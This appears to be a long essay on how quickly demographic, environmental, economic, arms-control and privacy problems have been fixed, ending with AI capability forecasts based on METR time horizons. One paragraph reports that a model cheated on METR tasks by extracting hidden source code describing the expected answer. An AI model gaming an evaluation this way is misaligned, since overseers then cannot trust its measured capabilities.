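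Hungary looked more promising for a while. It offered parents tax exemptions, subsidised loans and housing grants, and fertility rose from 1.23 in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021. By 2024 it was back below 1.4. Such policies are hard to judge partly because a bonus may persuade couples to have children sooner without having more of them. The yearly rate then rises for some time and falls later.

Coercion produced the fastest rise in fertility on record, but it didn't last. Romania's dictatorship banned most abortions in 1966, and the fertility rate almost doubled within a year, from 1.9 to 3.7. The rate then fell for most of the next two decades as people found ways around the ban. Many women died from illegal abortions.

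The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso report in *After the Spike* (2025) that the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries, and that none of those countries has returned to replacement level. Recovery may still be possible, since few governments have tried very hard for very long, but nobody can predict when a reform will succeed when none has yet worked anywhere.

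A recovery in births would also take about 20 years to help with ageing, because the extra babies add to the number of people whom workers have to support until they start work themselves. Governments can get results sooner by raising pension ages or admitting more immigrants of working age, but even these measures may be slow. The US Congress voted in 1983 to raise the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, but phased the change in so gradually that the last step comes in 2027, when people born in 1960 turn 67.

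### The ozone layer

Environmental treaties have one famous success, the protection of the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to it, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

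Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the Vienna Convention of 1985 as the first step in protecting the ozone layer, though it committed countries to little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). At first, the protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it repeatedly as the science became clearer and companies found substitutes. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

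Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. They are still phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, less damaging gases that manufacturers used as temporary substitutes.

The chemicals already released remain in the atmosphere for decades. Their level over Antarctica peaked around 2000, 13 years after the protocol, and by 2025 had fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

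In this fast case, the treaty came 13 years after the first warning, developing countries gave up CFCs 23 years later, and the Antarctic ozone layer recovers 56 years after that. The whole repair takes 92 years, but people avoided most of the damage long before the end because the danger stopped growing once the chemicals peaked.

A single year's measurements are weak evidence about the ozone layer's recovery. The ozone hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025, but the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring in 2026. NOAA (2026), the American agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributes its size in 2026 to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

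The ozone layer's recovery could still be delayed. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, known as feedstocks, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that such emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from feedstocks and space debris at up to a decade, which would move full recovery into the 2070s. In November 2025, governments postponed a decision on feedstocks. The full version of the next assessment, due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise the dates.

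The treaty also had a side effect, as many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut HFCs too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Seven years from signature to peak is very quick for an international agreement, and it probably helped that the institutions, the fund and the habit of compliance already existed.

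### The climate

Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, only five years after the Montreal Protocol. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and China, as a developing country, had no target. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country agreed to make a pledge of its own choosing. The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C (Hindustan Times, *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, 2026).

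Countries took 23 years to get from the UN climate convention to the Paris Agreement, in which they agreed on a goal but not on who would do what to reach it. Emissions are now roughly 50% higher than in 1990.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports every year on the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions cuts countries have promised and those the temperature goal requires. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarizes the October 2026 report. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose, but this was offset by a larger fall in emissions from land use, partly because wildfires were milder.

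UNEP has given up on keeping warming below 1.5°C, or even 1.6°C. In the best path it assesses, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. To follow that path, the world would have to cut emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' pledges, if all kept, would cut them by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. The gap in 2035 would be about 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year, or about a third of current global emissions.

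Warming is projected to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and continue similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets (adding no more greenhouse gas than they remove). The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Five years ago, the projection based on net-zero pledges was 2.2°C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), so the summits held since then have lowered it by about 0.1°C.

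Progress can also go backwards. The University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a summary of UNEP's previous edition, puts warming under current climate pledges at 2.3–2.5°C. The estimate is now 2.6°C, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement and partly because scientists have revised past emissions upwards. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

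Yeniçağ's *BM 2026 İklim Raporu* (2026) reports that renewable sources produced 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, more than coal for the first time. Mohamed Adow, who runs the think tank Power Shift Africa, says in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* that governments are not moving away from fossil fuels quickly enough to match this growth. A new solar farm cuts emissions only if somebody burns less coal or gas as a result, and much of the new supply has gone to meet new demand.

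### Why ozone went faster

It is tempting to conclude that governments just tried harder over ozone. They did act well, but they had an easier problem.

A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. A government could meet with all the producers in its country at once. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, steelworks, farms and cleared forests. The G20, a group of the largest economies, accounts for three-quarters of emissions, but each of those countries has many separate owners and users of these sources.

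The companies that made CFCs could also make the substitutes. A ban might profit them if it forced customers to buy a newer and more expensive product. An oil company has less to gain from a ban on fossil fuels, because its oilfields would lose value and somebody else might sell the solar panels. Cheap wind and solar power arrived only in the 2010s, about two decades after the climate convention, and cement-making and long-distance flights still have no cheap replacement for fossil fuels.

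Protecting the ozone layer costs far less than stopping climate change. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries will have $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, while replacing the world's energy system costs trillions. Comparing the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American officials expected the ozone cuts to be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country joined in. Few countries can expect the same from cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone.

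The Montreal Protocol was well designed too. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive, and it gave developing countries money and extra time. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Monitoring still has gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reports that atmospheric levels of the hydrofluorocarbon HFC-23 don't match the emissions countries report, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

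Even with better politics, the physical system would respond slowly. Ozone forms naturally, so the ozone layer recovers as the chlorine disappears. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. A large part of what people emit stays in the air for centuries, so halving emissions only slows the warming. Temperatures stop rising roughly when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and they don't fall much by themselves after that. Every five years of emissions at today's rate adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

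Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about eight years of current emissions, from the atmosphere this century and storing it permanently. UNEP is unsure whether removal on this scale is possible. "Returning to 1.5ºC doesn't mean we return to the same world we left," a scientist named Roberts says in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Some damage would remain because ice sheets take centuries to respond and extinct species don't return.

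Protecting people from a warmer climate is a more modest aim and does not require the atmosphere to change, but it can still take a long time. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 300 people in England, Parliament took until 1972 to authorise a barrier across the Thames. The barrier made London safer as soon as it was working, but that took until 1982, 29 years after the flood.

### What would count as fixed?

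The answer depends heavily on what counts as fixed. A population problem might count as fixed when birth rates reach a chosen level, when the population stops growing, or when public finances can support the population's mix of ages. A government could meet the first test in 15 years and the second in 60. For climate, the loosest test is that emissions are falling steadily, and the strictest is that the global temperature is back within the limit governments promised.

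The dates below are the earliest one could defend with a published projection or a precedent, not the most likely. Several depend on governments doing things they have so far failed to do.

| Problem | Test for "fixed" | Earliest defensible date | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | World population stops rising | 2060s; mid-2080s on the UN's main projection | Fertility falls faster in Africa than the UN expects |
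| Ageing | The number of workers per pensioner starts to recover through higher birth rates | About 2050 | Fertility returns to replacement by 2030, which has no precedent |
| Ageing | Pensions and budgets fit an older population | 2040s | Governments pass reforms within a few years and phase them in faster than the United States did |
| Ozone | The layer is back to its 1980 state | 2040 for most of the world, 2066 over the Antarctic | Feedstock emissions come under control |
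| Climate | Warming stops | About 2050 | Emissions fall by about 6% a year from now until 2035, and keep falling |
| Climate | Warming is back to 1.5°C | About 2100, with a 50% chance | The same cuts, and carbon removal on a huge scale |

The date in the 2060s comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which in 2020 projected that the population would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064. Its researchers expected girls' education and access to contraception to lower fertility faster than the UN expected. The first date for ageing adds 20 years, for children to grow up, to an optimistic guess about births, and it would be only the beginning of a recovery.

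UNEP expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100 under present policies, so there is no projected date for solving climate change. A government that wanted every problem in the table solved before it allowed some other change would therefore wait until at least the end of the century. If it required only working policies, with emissions falling and pension reforms in law, that condition might be met in the 2030s, although the population and the atmosphere would take several more decades to respond.

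## How fast can economic, peace and privacy problems be fixed?

Economic, diplomatic and legal problems have fewer physical limits on how fast they can be fixed than environmental or demographic ones. Chemistry limits how fast the ozone layer recovers, and lifespans limit how fast a population changes, but money can reach a bank account overnight, and two governments can withdraw weapons within months if both want to. Most of the delay comes from agreeing on a reform and carrying it out, and the results can be reversed as quickly as they were achieved.

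### Cash within weeks

On 27 March 2020, ten days after the White House backed direct payments to Americans, President Trump signed a law giving most adults $1,200. The first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. By early June the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, had made about 159 million payments.

The agency could pay people so quickly because it already had the bank details of those who had received tax refunds. People whose incomes were too low to require a tax return were harder to find, and in September the agency wrote to about nine million of them who might have missed a payment. In its hurry, it had also sent about $1.4 billion to people who had died.

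Some poorer countries were just as quick. India paid about 200 million women through bank accounts, most of them opened under a programme begun in 2014. Togo had no such accounts, but it had just held an election and had an up-to-date voter register. Its government built a payment system in about ten days and sent money to more than half a million people by mobile phone.

Many countries still have little social protection to build on. According to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*, 2023 was the first year in which more than half of the world's people had at least one kind of social protection, but benefits reached only 16.7% of the unemployed.

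The gains can end just as quickly. In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit, a benefit for families, and extended it in full to parents with little or no income. Monthly payments began in July. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such benefits, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record. Congress let the increase lapse at the end of the year, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022.

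### A tax that took more than a decade

A multinational company can avoid tax by booking its profits in a country with low rates. For example, a subsidiary there may own the company's patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. Countries then cut their rates to attract these profits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began coordinated work on the problem in 2013, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Primer on Digital Service Taxes and the OECD's Two Pillars* (2025).

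Countries took eight years to agree on how to tax large multinationals. In October 2021, 136 countries and jurisdictions accepted a plan with two parts. The first would let countries tax a share of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers there, even if the companies have no offices in the country. The OECD put that share at more than $125 billion. The second was a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, to start in 2023.

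The minimum tax is designed so that a tax haven that refuses to join gives up revenue without saving companies any money. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country where it pays 5% tax. It then owes another €10 million to bring the rate up to 15%. (The real calculation first deducts an allowance for staff and buildings.) The country where it earned the profit can collect this top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

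Even so, each country had to pass its own law. The European Union adopted its rules in late 2022 and Britain in 2023, and most rich countries apart from the United States began applying the tax in 2024. According to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), more than 60 countries had implemented it by August 2026. That is fewer than half of those that signed.

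Some of the delays come from disputes over other issues. Israel's law took effect at the start of 2026, but Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* reports that opposition politicians held up the regulations needed to apply it because they first wanted the government to grant tax benefits to donors to several hundred charities.

The United States then weakened the agreement. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew from it by executive order, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes. His administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies, and Congress was drafting a tax to do so. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that foreign governments collect on profits earned elsewhere. In return, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant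 Tax Measures Remain in Flux for Large Multinational Groups*, Congress dropped the retaliatory tax from its bill. The wider group of 147 jurisdictions accepted the exemption in January 2026.

A country can still collect the top-up on what an American company earns in that country. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland's government, which resisted the 15% rate until a day before the 2021 deal, now expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. But if a haven declines to tax an American company, other countries can no longer collect the top-up in its place, so havens have less reason to join.

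Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the compromise to losing the tax. They write for a group that campaigns against tax havens, which gives their support some weight. The plan to share out the largest companies' profits has fared worse. *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026) reports that in October 2026, five years after the agreement, governments asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy.

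### Poverty has stopped falling

Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) roughly estimates that 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mainly because incomes in East and South Asia grew quickly.

Progress against extreme poverty has nearly stopped. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the extreme poverty rate at about one person in ten, the same as in 2019. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today. A September update from the World Bank (2026) shows a small improvement, from 10.1% in 2024 to an estimated 9.8% in 2026. But the update also lowered the 2024 estimate by 0.3 percentage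 points, mostly because of a new survey in South Asia. That revision is as large as the improvement, so the improvement may not mean much.

The countries that cut poverty fastest have largely finished, and those where most poor people now live are making little progress. Over half of the extremely poor live in countries where extreme poverty has risen in the past ten years, and these countries' populations are also growing much faster. Mahler calculates that if every country stays on its present path, the global rate will reach about 15% by 2050, with more than 600 million additional people in extreme poverty. This is an extrapolation, and one large country can change the total, as China did. Still, 43 countries are not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Cash from abroad can help people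 in these countries, but it doesn't end civil wars.

### Why sharing ownership is slower than paying cash

A government can borrow money and pay it out without immediately taking anything from anyone or needing another country's consent, and millions of people notice the benefit at once. By contrast, a tax on multinationals creates losers who can lobby or move their profits, and each country is tempted to let the others go first.

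Sharing ownership is also slow because the owners have legal rights, so a government must buy them out, fight them in court, or acquire their companies gradually. In the 1970s the Swedish trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed the gradual method. Large companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds run for their workers. If a company's profits were 10% of its value, the funds would gain about 2% of the company each year, and the old owners' share would be multiplied by about 0.98 each year. After 35 years the old owners would hold 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, and the workers would have a majority.

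The funds never got that far. After years of opposition from business, Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the government elected in 1991 abolished them.

Alaska had an easier task because its new oil revenue had no private owner who would lose out. Voters approved a permanent fund in 1976, and residents received their first yearly dividend in 1982. Ownership can also change quickly by force. Under American occupation after the Second World War, Japan's government bought out most of its landlords within about four years, for sums that inflation had made almost worthless, and sold the land to tenant farmers. The reform lasted, but it depended on an occupying army's power to overrule the landlords, which few governments have.

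### More wars and more weapons

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly count, *UCDP* (2026), records 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Thirteen caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, though Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses the same programme's data and gives a total of more than 255,000.

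The records need context because the programme counts a conflict once fighting kills 25 people in a year. A border clash can therefore add as much to the number of conflicts as the war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. The world also has more than three times as many people as in 1946, and many more states. But conflict is plainly increasing, and governments are preparing for more. World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, according to *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI puts this at 2.5% of the world's economic output, the highest share since 2009. American spending fell, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine, but spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%.

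The peace condition that matters most for advanced AI is that rival powers can agree on limits and check that they are kept. This is narrower than world peace, whose date could only be guessed. Nuclear arms control is a better guide to how long such agreements take, and is probably the closest precedent for an AI treaty.

### Nuclear arms control

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took more than 19 years from the first talks to the last required cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in June 1982. The Soviet side walked out in late 1983, after American missiles arrived in Europe, and talks resumed only in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty in July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries instead of one, so the treaty came into force only in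 December 1994. The two sides then had seven years to cut to 6,000 warheads each, as the treaty counted them, and finished in December 2001.

Its successor, New START, was negotiated much more quickly. START expired in December 2009, and the two countries signed the new treaty in April 2010, after about a year of talks. The negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from the first treaty. New START came into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads from February 2018. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

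Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, the United States and Russia extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a legally binding limit, almost six years after the last inspections under the treaty.

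Some of the progress on nuclear arms has lasted. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. A country that wants to return to its old stockpile has to rebuild the weapons, which takes much longer than leaving a treaty.

Governments have sometimes reduced their arsenals without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Americans had brought most of the weapons home by the following summer. But the promises included no inspections, and outsiders could never confirm how fully Russia had kept its promises.

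### The Iran deal

Iran's nuclear programme alarmed other governments after an opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. European countries opened talks in 2003, and ten years of failed offers and tightening sanctions followed. In November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on a temporary freeze. They reached a full agreement in July 2015. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb, and to accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

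Iran carried out the first steps within six months. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that it would then need a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

In May 2018, after the deal had been in full operation for 28 months, President Trump withdrew from it and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. The deal was easy to abandon because President Obama, who lacked the votes in the Senate, had never submitted it as a treaty. Iran began exceeding the limits a year after the withdrawal, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to the level needed for weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

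### France and Germany

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. In May 1950, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting the two countries' coal and steel under a shared authority, so that neither could secretly arm against the other. Within a year, six countries had signed a treaty to create the authority, which began work in 1952.

Other steps took longer. The French parliament rejected a joint European army in 1954. France held on to the Saar, a German coal region, until the start of 1957, after the region's voters had rejected a plan for European control. The six countries agreed on a common market that March. In January 1963, less than 13 years after Schuman's proposal, France and West Germany signed the Élysée Treaty, which committed their leaders to regular meetings. That year they also set up an office for youth exchanges, which has since sent millions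 of young people across the border. The peace between the two countries has now lasted more than 80 years.

The circumstances were unusual, because Germany had lost completely, Allied troops were on its soil, and both countries feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. An earlier attempt had failed. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, which won their negotiators the Nobel Peace Prize, Germany accepted its western border and agreed to keep its troops out of the Rhineland. Hitler sent them back in 1936. So a good agreement wasn't enough to secure peace, and the first ten years of good relations were little evidence that it would last.

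### Privacy law in Europe

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed common rules on personal data in 1990, and governments adopted them in 1995 as a directive. Each country had to write the rules into its own law by 1998, so the details and penalties varied. The directive also came before Google, Facebook and smartphones.

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's 1995 data protection law. Members of the European Parliament put forward almost 4,000 amendments, many of them written with help from companies. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the United States was collecting foreigners' data from large internet companies, which made it harder to argue for weak rules. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, companies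 must have a legal basis for using personal data and let people see or delete it, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

The GDPR took six years from proposal to application, and enforcing it has taken longer. An international company deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it has its headquarters, so a large share of the most important cases goes to Ireland. In 2013 the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. After two rulings by the EU's highest court, the regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, a record €1.2 billion in May 2023, about 1% of its annual revenue. By January 2025 European regulators had imposed a total of about €5.9 billion in fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

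It is harder to tell whether people have more privacy. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how many outside technology companies received data from websites that Europeans visited. The number fell by about 15% when the GDPR took effect, but had recovered by the end of 2018. Google lost less business than its smaller rivals. The study covers only one kind of tracking in the first few months, before the large fines, but it shows that a law can change practice only briefly. Some damage is permanent, because nobody can take back data that others have already copied.

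The same EU institutions can act much faster to reduce privacy. After the London bombings of July 2005, the Commission proposed making phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. The EU adopted the law less than six months after the proposal. Its highest court struck the law down eight years later, in 2014.

### The United States and China

Congress has never passed a general privacy law for companies, only narrow ones. One, from 1988, protects records of video rentals. Congress passed it after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, presumably because legislators feared their own rentals could be published too. In 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared it would override their state's stronger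 rules.

California passed its privacy law in a week in June 2018. A property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version to a public vote, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature acted by the deadline. Around 20 states now have general privacy laws, but most are weaker than California's. Federal regulators required internet providers in 2016 to get consent before selling customers' browsing histories, but Congress cancelled the rule in 2017 before it took effect.

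China published a draft Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020, adopted it in August 2021, and brought it into force that November. The law resembles the GDPR and allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. In 2022 the authorities fined the taxi-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion under this and other laws. China was fast because the Communist Party doesn't need to bargain with an opposition, but for the same reason nobody outside the Party can make it obey the law. The law gives officials wide exemptions, and police surveillance continues.

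Europeans and Americans can turn to independent courts, which is a large difference. But the GDPR doesn't cover national security either, and most American state privacy laws apply only to companies. The reforms of the past decade have mainly limited what businesses may do with personal data. They do much less to stop a small group that controls the government from using that data to stay in power, which is the greater danger when advanced AI arrives.

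### What made some reforms fast

| Reform | Time to agree | Time to carry out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cash payments, 2020 | 10 days | 2 weeks to the first payments | Ended as planned |
| Global minimum tax | 8 years | Over 5 years and unfinished | American companies partly exempt |
| START | 9 years | 10 years | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 1 year | 8 years | Inspections ended in 2020, treaty in 2026 |
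| Iran deal | 20 months after the freeze | 6 months | The United States left in 2018 |
| French–German coal and steel | 11 months | 15 months | Grew into the European Union |
| GDPR | 4 years | 2 years | In force, with slow enforcement |
| China's privacy law | 10 months | 10 weeks | In force, with wide exemptions for the state |

These cases are not a random sample, so they can suggest causes but can't prove them. A crisis helps most clearly at the first stage, because it persuades people that doing nothing is worse than acting, but it doesn't ensure that they choose well. Crises led to cash payments during the pandemic and to mass storage of phone records after the London bombings. The payments also came quickly because one government could act alone and the public could see the benefit immediately.

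How quickly countries agree on a treaty seems to depend more on what they want from each other than on how many of them there are. The two parties to START took nine years to agree on it, while six countries settled the coal and steel treaty in eleven months.

Existing systems may be the most useful condition for a fast fix, because governments can build them before they need them. The two START treaties are the best comparison, because both were between Washington and Moscow and covered the same kind of weapon. Relations were better in 2009 than in 1982, which explains some of the difference in speed, but the second team of negotiators also started with a tested way to count warheads. Similarly, America already had tax records to use for its payments, and Togo had its voter register.

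Deadlines and unattractive alternatives can also make governments act faster. California's legislators faced a public vote on a stricter law, and countries adopted the minimum tax partly because other countries would otherwise collect the tax.

Reversals are common. Of the eight reforms in the table, only the two privacy laws are still in force without having lost a major participant. The coal and steel treaty expired as planned in 2002, after 50 years, and the European Union took over its work. Even the GDPR may be weakened, since the European Commission proposed narrowing what counts as personal data in November 2025. The need for broad agreement slowed the GDPR down, but it now helps protect the law from repeal. Repeal would take a new law supported by the European Parliament and most member governments, whereas one president could withdraw the United States from the Iran deal.

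Reforms passed quickly can sometimes last. President Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress his plan for old-age pensions in January 1935, during the Depression, and signed the Social Security Act in August. Monthly pensions began in 1940. The scheme initially left out farm and domestic workers, but it has lasted for more than 90 years. Roosevelt had insisted on funding it through contributions from wages, so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and no politician would dare take them away.

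## How much time is left before advanced AI?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Yet many experts expect AGI around the middle of the century. Researchers can't measure how far away AGI is while people define it so differently, but they can measure how fast AI is improving.

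### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, a term METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

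The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that the human testers start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is about what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can reliably do two-hour tasks. One model with a horizon of just over two hours always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

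METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. It relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

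The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so getting from one to the other takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year around the middle of 2028, but at seven months, not until early 2030. Both dates assume that the trend continues.

Measurements of AI time horizons have become unreliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored the cheating.

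*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, introduced METR's replacement tasks, which are much longer and include some that require judgement. The trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the judgement tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff thought none of the designs were useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding and maths problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no automatic way to mark a choice of research direction.

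Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the horizon is badly misleading even for AI research. He compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work, where tasks are messier than in a test. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend, if extended, would predict. His comparison covers only a few months and leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't released similar data. But it is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a week-long horizon can replace an employee for a week.

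### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on an easy test and a hard one aren't comparable, so Epoch uses models that took both to estimate each test's difficulty, then puts all models on one scale. According to Epoch, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

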